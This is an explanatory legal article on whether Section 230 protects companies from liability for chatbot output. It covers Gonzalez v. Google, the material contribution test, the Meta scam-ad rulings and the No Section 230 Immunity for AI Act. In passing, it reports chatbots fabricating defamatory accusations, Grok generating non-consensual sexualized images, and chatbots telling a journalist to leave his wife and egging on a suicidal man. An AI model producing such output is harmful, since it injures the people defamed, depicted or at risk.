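# Section 230 and liability for chatbot output after Gonzalez v. Google

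## What Section 230 protects and what Gonzalez v. Google left undecided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a 1996 US federal law that protects online services from liability for material that other people provide. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant on Yelp, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not Yelp. Congress wrote the law in the days of chat rooms and bulletin boards, and courts have since applied it to search engines, social networks and video sites. The law fits less easily with generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to a prompt. When a chatbot answers a question, no other person has obviously written the answer, so it is unclear whether the company behind the chatbot can call it someone else's words. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it could not during the Supreme Court's February 2023 oral argument in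 Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

A suit over chatbot output raises two separate questions: whether Section 230 blocks the claim, and whether the claim would succeed without Section 230. If a court rejects the Section 230 defense, the plaintiff must still prove defamation, negligence or whatever other wrong the suit alleges.

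### The text and its three conditions

The central rule of Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) is subsection (c)(1), which forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Appeals courts divide this rule into three conditions, which the Ninth Circuit restated in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026): the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must have come from another information content provider. A defendant that fails to meet any one of these conditions cannot use Section 230 against that claim.

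Most online companies easily meet the first condition. An interactive computer service is any information service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. At the Gonzalez argument, the family's lawyer said that the Supreme Court itself technically qualifies because it has a website (official record reproduced in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Subsection (f)(4) defines an access software provider as a provider of software or tools that "filter, screen, allow, or disallow" content, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, or transmit, display, search, organize or translate it.

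The second condition depends on the duty the defendant allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring what users post, the claim treats it as a publisher. A single lawsuit can include some claims that meet this condition and others that don't. In Doe v. Facebook, a woman sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Instagram should have verified users' identities and ages, because it saw such checks as part of Meta's role as a publisher. It let her pursue the claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, since Meta could improve its reporting tools without necessarily monitoring anyone's posts.

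The third condition is the hardest to apply to chatbots. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part", a service can lose protection for content that a user mostly wrote, if the service materially contributed to what makes it unlawful. Two hypotheticals from the Gonzalez argument illustrate the limit. Justice Samuel Alito imagined that a restaurant owner posts a fake video of rats in a rival's kitchen, and that YouTube knows the video is false but refuses to take it down. Malcolm Stewart, arguing for the US government, answered that Section 230 would still protect YouTube. But Stewart said YouTube would be liable for its own blurb if it circulated a video with a blurb stating that John Smith is a murderer. The blurb is first-party content because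 YouTube wrote it, while a video made by someone else is third-party content.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes or restricts material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and it protects those who supply the technical means of doing so. Subsections (c)(1) and (c)(2) both respond to a problem the Ninth Circuit recounted in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). Courts had held services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts liable for the posts they missed, which gave every service a reason not to moderate at all. Congress was most alarmed by *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a decision against an early online service.

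Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking claims. It overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and this accounts for much of its practical effect because defamation, negligence and product liability are mainly matters of state law.

### The suit against YouTube

In November 2015, ISIS attackers in Paris killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Antiterrorism Act. That law lets US nationals sue anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that Google had helped ISIS recruit by letting it post videos on YouTube and by using algorithms to recommend those videos to users.

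A federal district court ruled for Google, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly agreed. It held that Section 230 protects recommendations, at least where the algorithm treats all content on the site similarly. Lawyers call this the "neutral tools" test. A neutral tool is a feature that users can put to lawful or unlawful use and that adds nothing unlawful itself. The majority admitted that Section 230 "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would", as Howe reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, but it left the remedy to Congress. Section 230 did not bar a few of the claims. *The Taamneh and Gonzalez Rulings, Explained* (Shanes, Sweeney and Jovanovic, 2023) describes these as allegations that Google had shared revenue from ISIS videos with the group. The family did not take them to the Supreme Court.

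The Supreme Court agreed in Gonzalez to decide whether Section 230 covers targeted recommendations of third-party content. At the same time, it took up Twitter v. Taamneh, a suit by the family of Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian whom ISIS killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The only question in Taamneh was whether social media companies had aided and abetted terrorism, so the case did not involve Section 230.

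At the Gonzalez argument on 21 February 2023, the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, dropped any claim that YouTube should have removed the ISIS videos. He relied only on YouTube's recommendations, arguing that YouTube helps create the thumbnails and so publishes content of its own. Stewart did not accept the thumbnail argument, but he argued that YouTube's choice of which video to send to which viewer is its own conduct, which Section 230 does not protect. Lisa Blatt, for Google, replied that all publishing requires organization, so either theory would always let plaintiffs get around the law by suing over how content is arranged instead of the content itself.

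Several justices seemed reluctant to settle this. Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 a "pre-algorithm statute" and said she and her colleagues were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the Court would need to address Section 230 if the plaintiffs lost in Taamneh.

On 18 May 2023, a unanimous Court rejected the Taamneh claims. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies' relationship with ISIS appeared to be "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as their relationship with their other users. The Court disposed of Gonzalez the same day in an unsigned three-page opinion. Schnapper had conceded that the two complaints were materially identical (Inside Class Actions, *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google*, 2023), so the Gonzalez complaint seemed to fail as well. The justices wrote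 that it stated "little if any claim for relief" even apart from Section 230, and they declined to apply Section 230 to it. They vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for that court to reconsider in light of Taamneh.

The Court did not decide whether Section 230 blocked the claim in Gonzalez because it found the claim too weak to succeed anyway. That finding was limited, because Gonzalez and its companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, both reached the Court on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a suit at the start, when a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a short concurrence that there was no factual record, and that different allegations and records might lead to different conclusions.

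### Gorsuch's remark

Gorsuch raised AI while questioning Schnapper. He proposed that a company that is "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", all activities listed in (f)(4), is an access software provider and normally has protection. On his reading, a company must do something beyond those four activities to become a content provider under (f)(3).

He then restated what he took to be Schnapper's argument, that the neutral tools test is wrong because AI can generate content even when it follows neutral rules. "[A]rtificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today", he said. Such content goes beyond the four verbs, he continued, "[a]nd that is not protected". He said "let's assume that's right" and asked what would follow for YouTube. The Court might find that a recommendation is YouTube's own content, or that it is closer to picking and choosing, or it might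 tell the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case without the neutral tools test. Schnapper answered that this was "not our theory", then agreed that software could create something of its own, such as a catalogue of ISIS videos, and that Section 230 would not cover it.

Gorsuch attributed the point about AI to the lawyer he was questioning and assumed it in order to ask about something else. He put a similar passage to Stewart as a summary of the government's position, and Thomas called the idea "Justice Gorsuch's hypothetical". Gorsuch spoke for himself only with Blatt, telling her that providing content must mean something more than the (f)(4) activities, and that "you can use algorithms as well as persons to generate content". Blatt accepted that a service could, in principle, be liable for some content of its own. The conclusion about poetry and polemics follows fairly easily from what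 Gorsuch told Blatt, but he never stated it as his own view. No one in the courtroom had much reason to contest it, since ISIS had made the videos.

Schnapper objected to his reading of (f)(4), arguing that the subsection defines only one of three kinds of interactive computer service and that YouTube belongs to the other two. Stewart went further, arguing that a company that sorts and selects content remains an interactive computer service but is protected only from liability for the third-party content, so a plaintiff can still sue over unlawful sorting. Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised the opposite concern, that the law would defeat itself if organizing content both made a website an interactive computer service and removed its protection. The Court's opinion did not resolve these disagreements.

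No court has to follow Justice Gorsuch's remark at oral argument, though a judge in a chatbot case may find his reasoning persuasive. A court makes precedent through its decisions and the reasons it gives for them. Justices ask questions at oral argument to test a lawyer's position, often by assuming things they do not believe. Gorsuch was also only one of nine justices, and the Court later declined in its written opinion to interpret Section 230. Even a written opinion creates no precedent on a point the court merely took for granted. In California v. Meta, the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to its own earlier Section 230 cases.

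### Recommendations after Gonzalez

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects recommendations, and the appeals courts are divided. The main ruling against protection is Anderson v. TikTok (2024), in which the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore first-party content. It relied on Moody v. NetChoice, a Supreme Court decision of the same year that discussed a platform's selection of posts as expression under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in Doe v. Facebook (November 2026). It held that a plaintiff cannot avoid Section 230 by aiming her claim at Instagram's algorithms instead of the users' content they deliver, and that Moody had not overruled the circuit's earlier cases. That decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but the 2019 ruling it applied, Dyroff v. Ultimate Software, does. The Ninth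 Circuit's position is of limited help to a chatbot developer, because a recommended video is still content that a third party made.

### A defense, but no right to avoid suit

The Ninth Circuit has made Section 230 less useful to a defendant that fails to get claims dismissed early. California v. Meta, decided on 10 August 2026, arose from thousands of suits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general, who allege among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately. A party must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal, but federal courts make an exception for a ruling that conclusively settles an important issue, separate from the merits, that no later appeal could effectively review. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it a right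 not to face suit at all, and that a trial would destroy that right before an appeals court could uphold it.

The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", and dismissed the appeal. Meta's best textual argument relied on the clause in subsection (e)(3) that "[n]o cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, read the clause as a rule about which law prevails. She observed that Congress uses plain words when it wants to spare someone a trial, as in a public health statute that makes certain people "immune from suit and liability". The court had itself sometimes described Section 230 as immunity from suit, but never in a case where the difference affected the outcome. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have directly addressed the question, had reached the same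 result in 2016.

A defendant can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset. But if the judge refuses, the defendant must now go through the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court will review that decision. The trial judge can allow an earlier appeal, but in the Meta litigation she had already turned down one such request.

Critics say Section 230 was meant to prevent this very expense. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), by Mike Masnick, cites the same court's 2008 warning that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight off every doubtful claim. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that Meta can afford such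 litigation but many smaller services cannot. The cost does give plaintiffs more leverage to extract a settlement. But Masnick's title overstates the loss, because courts can still dismiss claims early. Less than three months later, in Doe v. Facebook, the same court upheld the dismissal under Section 230 of most of the claims against Meta before any trial.

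## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as content from someone else

In recommendation cases such as Doe v. Facebook, a user clearly made the post or video at issue, but in a chatbot case the two sides first have to argue about who made the content.

### The argument against protection

Critics of Section 230 protection for chatbot output argue that a language model composes new wording when it answers a question, and that composing counts as "creation or development", at least "in part". On this view, the company that runs the model is an information content provider, and the answer is its first-party content.

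In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023), the technology policy scholar Matt Perault made this argument the day after the Gonzalez hearing. He found it "difficult to imagine" that a court would disagree where a model drafts text on a topic or summarizes search results. He pointed out that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and that most Google results simply identify existing websites. He made an exception for products in which the model only ranks search results or picks which of their text to highlight. Perault did not welcome this conclusion. He expected companies to restrict their products and startups to suffer most, and he suggested a narrow, temporary immunity while researchers gathered evidence. He also observed that Congress could protect a model's answers by deleting "in part" from the definition.

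Models compose new wording for most answers, though not all, and how much of an answer is new depends on the product and the question. As Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a model predicts likely next words from the prompt and the words already produced, and it generally does not copy any one text. But a passage that appears often in the training data can come out word for word. Some systems only quote, while others search the web and paraphrase what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

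A company might accept that a chatbot's answer is new content but deny being its provider. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raises the possibility that the chatbot itself counts as a separate provider. But the definition requires a "person or entity", and Henderson and colleagues note that an AI system is neither. Most of the dispute is over whether composing an answer counts as "creation or development".

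### The case for protection

The lawyer Jess Miers made an early and detailed case for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). At the time, she worked for the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners included Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, as Hendrix (2023) noted in *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*.

Miers compared ChatGPT to a search engine, arguing that it produces nothing until a user prompts it and that its output consists entirely of third-party information gathered from the web. Courts had already protected search engines from liability for similar automatically generated text. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected the snippets that Google shows with its search results. In Obado v. Magedson (2014), a federal district court in New Jersey protected search suggestions that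 linked the plaintiff's name with damaging terms. Miers accepted that a company would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers into its chatbot.

Subsection (f)(4) offers some further support for treating a chatbot's answer as someone else's content. It lists "digest" and "reorganize" among the functions of an access software provider, and a chatbot that condenses a web page seems to digest it. If Congress expected protected services to digest content, it would be odd for a service to lose protection by doing so. But (f)(4) defines who can claim protection and does not settle whose content an answer is. Also, an accusation that appears in no source is not a digest. Gorsuch drew a distinction close to this one when he mentioned poetry and polemics.

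Miers's case is weakest where it claims that the output consists entirely of other people's information. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, accepts that a model chooses words according to patterns in its sources, but he replies that people also rely on words they have read elsewhere and the law does not excuse them for it. Section 230 protects someone who copies an existing post from the web onto a blog, but not someone who assembles a new libel by taking each word from a different web page. On this view, O'Kroley does not help a company whose model composes a libel, because Google had only reproduced the text at issue. Volokh adds that the injured person in an ordinary Section 230 case can at least in theory sue whoever wrote the post, whereas someone libeled by a model would have no one to sue if the law protected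 the company.

Miers was unsure of the point even in 2023, when she told a reader in the comments on her Techdirt article that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that a better one treats the user who writes the prompt as the creator. That December, in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023) wrote only that companies could "perhaps" rely on Section 230 for outputs derived entirely from third-party inputs.

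By early 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express "the developers' own editorial framing", which makes their providers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now expects generative AI to need its own immunity. At a Cato Institute conference reported in Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026), she said that training a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions". Defendants can still use her earlier arguments.

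### Material contribution

Courts treat a service as having helped with the "development" of content only if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, so showing where the words came from does not decide a case. The test comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to answer questions about matters such as their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from menus, and fair housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court denied protection for the menus because the site had written the allegedly discriminatory options and made users choose among them. It upheld protection for whatever users wrote in an open-ended "additional comments" box, even if it was discriminatory, because the site had not asked for anything unlawful there.

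In Kimzey v. Yelp (2016), the Ninth Circuit distinguished the actions needed to display content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable". This distinction is known as the material contribution test, and according to Volokh, the Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits have endorsed it too.

The neutral tool argument compares chatbots to the comments box in Roommates.com. Miers argued in 2023 that ChatGPT works much like that box, since the user can type anything and nothing about the service encourages unlawful requests. But the box published what the user had typed, while a chatbot can answer an innocent question with an accusation that no one has ever made. Miers also quoted the court's statement that sites are immune if they neither encourage illegal content nor require users to enter it. Volokh answers that the court was describing websites that republish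 what users enter, not sites that create libelous content from material they found online.

The argument against protection also has a gap under this test. A model can write every word of an answer and still contribute nothing to what makes it unlawful, if the unlawful part came from another source.

### Five answers about one person

Suppose a blog states that Dana Reed, a bookkeeper who has never stolen anything, stole from a client. A user asks a chatbot about her.

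If the chatbot quotes the blog word for word, Section 230 very probably protects the company, because the blogger wrote the accusation and the company has done what Google did in O'Kroley. The main risk is that the quotation leaves out words that change its meaning. Henderson and colleagues found a case in which Google answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a website's list of things *not* to do, presented as advice. If the blog had said that rumors of theft by Reed were untrue, and the chatbot quoted only the rumors, the company itself would have contributed the falsehood.

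It is less certain that Section 230 protects an accurate summary, but the company still has the better argument, because the accusation is the blogger's even if the wording is new. Even Volokh concedes that a program that accurately summarizes its sources "may still be immune". Perault would probably disagree, since he gave summaries of search results as an example of developing content. Small changes could also matter. If the blog reported only that a former client suspected Reed, and the chatbot stated that she was a thief, the company could no longer say that the blogger had supplied the whole accusation.

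Suppose that a court once convicted a different Dana Reed of theft, and the chatbot attributes that conviction to the bookkeeper. The court record is true, but the chatbot created a falsehood by merging the two women's records, so the company has probably made a material contribution. The company would have a stronger defense if its product had merely listed both records under the same name, as a search engine might, and left the reader to confuse them, or if some website had confused the two women first.

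The case for protection is weakest when the chatbot invents an accusation that no source has ever made, such as that Reed took bribes. ChatGPT did this to Mark Lemley, one of Henderson's co-authors, when it falsely stated that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model associated him with trade secrets because he has written about them. Volokh thinks a company is "surely" making a material contribution when its program produces false accusations from text that contains none, and it is hard to see who else could have made it. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about proof. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the remixing defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. Reed may find that hard to prove when the training data includes much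 of the web.

A request for a false accusation is the hardest of the five to predict. If the user asks for a news story saying that Reed stole from a client, the user has supplied the accusation, so the chatbot is much more like a comments box. Protection seems likely if the chatbot only corrects the grammar of a story the user has written. But a model that writes the story from scratch may add a sum of money, a date and a quotation from the police, which make the accusation more believable. A court could treat the user as the source of everything that makes the story defamatory, or it could hold the company responsible for the details. Miers told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That may be a good reason to find the company not at fault, but Section 230 protection does not depend on whether a service has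 safeguards.

### Between the two blanket rules

If the result changes this much from one answer to the next, any single rule for generative AI will often be wrong. Henderson and colleagues reject protecting all output, because models frequently produce new content. They also reject protecting none of it, because no safeguard works every time, so some models could become impossible to release, and because protection for other online services might weaken. They want courts to look at how each system works. On their analysis, a system that only quotes has the strongest claim to protection, one that generates text freely has the weakest, and retrieval-augmented systems fall somewhere in between.

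They also point out that Section 230 could discourage companies from making their models safer. Companies do this partly by paying people to write good answers and rate the model's output, then training the model on the results. The more a company shapes answers this way, the more those answers resemble its own speech, though ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction may not have the same effect. A company might therefore lose its protection if it trains its model to avoid or rewrite horrific text from the web, but keep it if the model repeats that text verbatim. Congress passed Section 230 after Stratton Oakmont to remove much the same incentive.

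Their proposed remedy draws on subsection (c)(2), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material. They argue that trying to remove false speech should not make a company liable if it would not otherwise be. But they acknowledge that courts may not extend (c)(2) to a model whose messages the company has crafted by hand.

The problem is serious for systems that mostly quote, but it matters less for an ordinary chatbot. Even without safety training, a chatbot composes its answers and, on the article's analysis, would often lack protection anyway. Different kinds of training also should not count equally under the material contribution test. A company that teaches its model to refuse questions about people's crimes does not, by doing so, contribute to a false accusation the model makes anyway.

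*Generative AI Is Doomed* (Goldman, 2024), by Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, describes four ways the law might divide responsibility between the model and its user: the model publishes content to the user, the model carries out the user's instructions, the two are co-creators, or neither is responsible. Goldman calls co-creation a status "without clear legal precedent" and does not endorse it. Co-creation fits the requested news story about Reed rather well, but it would not necessarily protect the company. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argues that Section 230 does not apply even if the company, the user and the people who wrote the training data are all co-creators, because the company helped to develop the content "in whole or in part". This argument omits a step, since the material contribution test still requires a court to ask which of them supplied the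 unlawful element.

Some recent scholarship focuses more on what the law should become. Cistulli (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, proposes duties that depend on the level of risk and on a company's capacity, to avoid stifling innovation by smaller firms. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that new technology usually needs new statutes and would rely mostly on general law, including tort and contract law. Neither proposal covers how a judge should apply the words "in part" today.

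### Two rulings on scam ads

Ryan predicted in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (2024) that courts would expressly deny protection to AI systems that materially contribute to content. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California did so in one suit against Meta and upheld Meta's protection in another. Both suits concerned Facebook ads for pump-and-dump schemes, in which scammers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded to buy.

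The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta lost money on a Chinese penny stock. One of the ads in the case appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, promoting a free trading group that claimed daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used three of Meta's advertising tools. One chose an ad's format, another mixed and matched images and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to produce new text and images.

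Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the offending content. Seeborg disagreed, holding that Section 230 allows a service to structure the information its users provide but not "to create the information itself". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes Seeborg's example. A Reuters journalist had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10 percent a week. The tool produced ads with that offer and added new lines, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language in the scam ads without the scammers' inspiration, but he called that language "still the creation of Meta".

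In Suddeth v. Meta, scammers ran ads that used the plaintiffs' likenesses and falsely claimed that the plaintiffs endorsed certain investments. The plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen to use the likenesses and make the false claims, while Meta had provided content-neutral tools for spreading the ads.

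Bouck most resembles the example in which a user requests a false story about Reed, because in both, someone with an unlawful aim supplies the idea and a model supplies some of the words. Seeborg's reasoning suggests that a company would lose protection for any false details its chatbot added. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the decision could be read more broadly, as denying protection for anything new that a model generates. But Seeborg was ruling only on a motion to dismiss. The Reuters test showed what Meta's tool could write, but the plaintiffs had not yet proved what it wrote in the ads that deceived them. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other judges.

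Seeborg relied on Forrest v. Meta, a 2024 district court decision that required even less of a contribution. As he described it, the Forrest court found it enough that Meta optimized an ad's appearance to drive engagement. That standard is harder to reconcile with Suddeth, because making an ad more attractive and showing it to more people can both help a fraud succeed without adding a false statement. Bouck is a stronger case for denying protection because Meta's AI allegedly wrote some of the false statements.

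Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the Bouck suit on 11 June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that bars certain state-law claims over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped create the fraudulent ads in order to get around Section 230. That argument made their case a suit about Meta's own false statements, which the 1998 law did not let them bring under state law. In July, another judge in the same district agreed and held that the law barred two similar suits against Meta.

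## What the law's authors and Congress have said about generative AI

In Bouck, Judge Seeborg had to decide from the statute's wording whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own AI writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230 and sponsored it together in the House of Representatives, have said since 2023 that it does not cover such text. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, is now a senator, and Cox, a California Republican, has left Congress.

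### Wyden and Cox on chatbots

Cox said in The Washington Post in March 2023, a few weeks after the Gonzalez argument, that to have immunity a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content". Section 230 "will not be a defense", he said, when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal (quoted in Reason).

On 19 May 2023, the day after the Supreme Court decided Gonzalez, a Marketplace interviewer asked Cox about a real case in which ChatGPT had falsely stated that a named law professor sexually harassed a student. ChatGPT had cited a Washington Post article as evidence. Cox answered that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that, in my view" (*Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, 2023). He expected existing laws to penalize developers whose products cause harm.

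That September the two men wrote together that the law does not protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT, "by definition, create content". In *The authors of Section 230*, Wyden and Cox (2023) nevertheless called the wider questions about AI "truly novel". Cox was then a director of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, so he had no obvious reason to want the industry exposed to more lawsuits.

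Wyden applied the same view to images in January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had it produce sexualized pictures of people without their consent. "AI chatbots are not protected by Section 230 for content they generate", he said in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*, and he urged the states to act against Musk. This was a harder case than the one Marketplace had put to Cox, in which ChatGPT had made up the accusation against the professor. Grok's users had asked for the pictures, so xAI could argue that the users were responsible for what made the pictures unlawful.

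Wyden has sometimes spoken as if the text leaves the question open. In KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026), an interview with an Oregon radio station, he said that Section 230 does not apply "because all the new communication is generative", but he also named AI as an area of the law he would like to see cleared up. Two weeks later he told the Cato Institute conference that Section 230 "should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate", according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). Miers replied on a panel there that a blanket rule against protecting generative AI would also reach systems that rank content or edit it without changing its meaning. Wyden's statement was narrower, covering only content the companies generate.

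### How much a court can take from this

A court does not have to accept any of these statements. The Supreme Court wrote in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011) that legislative history made after a law's enactment "is not a legitimate tool of statutory interpretation". Congress enacted the text of Section 230, and the members who voted for it could not have relied on what its sponsors said about chatbots some 28 years later. The House adopted the amendment in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4, and nobody knows how the other members would have classified ChatGPT.

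Judges who consult legislative history give more weight to what sponsors said at the time than to what they say later, but the earlier statements help very little here. On the day of the House vote, Wyden told C-SPAN that he wanted private companies' technology, not a "government censorship army", to keep obscene material away from children. He now recalls that he and Cox also wanted to protect startups, and an AI startup could cite that recollection to argue against him.

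The authors' reading of the text is more useful to a court than their recollections because the court can check it against the definition of an information content provider. But it leaves out the material contribution test. Cox would deny protection to a service that contributed to the content at all, even if its chatbot only summarized a blogger's accusation accurately. Their reading is much stronger when the chatbot invented the accusation.

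### Altman's testimony and the research service's analysis

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "the right framework" for his company's technology. All three witnesses that day agreed that Congress needed to act, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office. Altman's answer is better evidence of what he thought Congress should do than of what the existing law covers. He did not formally concede that OpenAI lacks protection, and the company has since raised Section 230 in court.

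The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing for members of Congress dated 28 December 2023, found that courts had not yet decided whether or how Section 230 applied to generative AI products. No defendant had raised a Section 230 defense in either of the two defamation suits the briefing discussed.

The briefing said the answer would probably depend on how a product generates its output and which part of the output is allegedly illegal. Its main precedent against protection was FTC v. Accusearch, in which a federal appeals court ruled against a website that sold information from confidential telephone records. Other people had supplied the records, but the website had paid them to do so. The briefing suggested that a court might see a similarity when an AI program assembles material from its training data into something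 that appears nowhere else online. The comparison is fairly loose, because Accusearch paid for the records that were illegal to disclose, while a chatbot company does not normally try to obtain false accusations.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already tried to settle the matter with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which they introduced on 14 June 2023. The bill, *S. 1993* (2023), would have made two short additions to Section 230.

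The operative clause would stop Section 230, except for subsection (c)(2)(A), from limiting a civil claim or criminal charge against an interactive computer service when the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The other addition defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

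The bill keeps (c)(2)(A), the protection for good-faith moderation, but not the related protection for companies that supply filtering tools, so the maker of an AI-based filter could lose that protection. Users would keep whatever protection they have now, because the clause covers only claims against providers. The bill creates no new grounds for a lawsuit.

Suppose a chatbot makes up an accusation that Dana Reed, the bookkeeper in the earlier example, took bribes. The clause clearly applies, since Reed is suing over something the company's generative AI wrote. She would not have to argue about material contribution, although she would probably have won that argument anyway. The bill would make more difference if the chatbot had quoted a blogger's accusation word for word. The company would lose its protection there too, because the definition depends on what a system can generate, even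 if it generated nothing new that time. A search engine that displayed the same passage without using generative AI would stay protected.

Now suppose a user types the accusation himself and posts it on a social network that offers an AI writing assistant, which he does not use. On the more natural reading, the network keeps its protection, because Reed's claim concerns the hosting of the post and the assistant had no part in that. But "involves" is vague. If the network had used a generative model to recommend the post or check it against the site's rules, Reed could argue that the conduct involved generative AI even though the user wrote every word. The Congressional Research Service read the bill in much this way, as removing protection from any claim that involves a provider's use of generative AI.

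### The arguments over the bill

Hawley argued that Congress had made a mistake by protecting social media companies and should not repeat it with generative AI, and that "[v]ictims deserve their day in court". Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions while they were still developing their products. In the Senate that December, Hawley gave two examples of harm. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a journalist that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Another chatbot had asked a man who wanted to die why he had not done it sooner, and the man later killed himself.

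Neither example shows that Section 230 prevented a lawsuit. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a hostile commentary that quotes the speech at length, asks what the journalist could have sued Microsoft for. The suicide is a much more serious case, but the man's family would still have had to prove that the company was at fault and that the chatbot's words caused his death.

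The critics mostly objected to the bill's breadth. Ten organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023. They warned that the definition would cover autocomplete and perhaps spellchecking, and that a social network could become liable for all its users' posts because it offered predictive text (R Street Institute, 2023). This reads the bill too broadly, because its wording requires some connection between the AI and the conduct at issue.

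The letter is more convincing about how suits would proceed. A plaintiff could survive a motion to dismiss by plausibly alleging that generative AI was somehow involved, and the site would often struggle to show that it was not. Users can generate text with a site's tool, save it and post it later, leaving the site no reliable way to recognize it. A site that used AI to moderate posts would also have to rely on (c)(2)(A), which requires it to show good faith. Good faith usually depends on facts that a court cannot settle at the start of a case.

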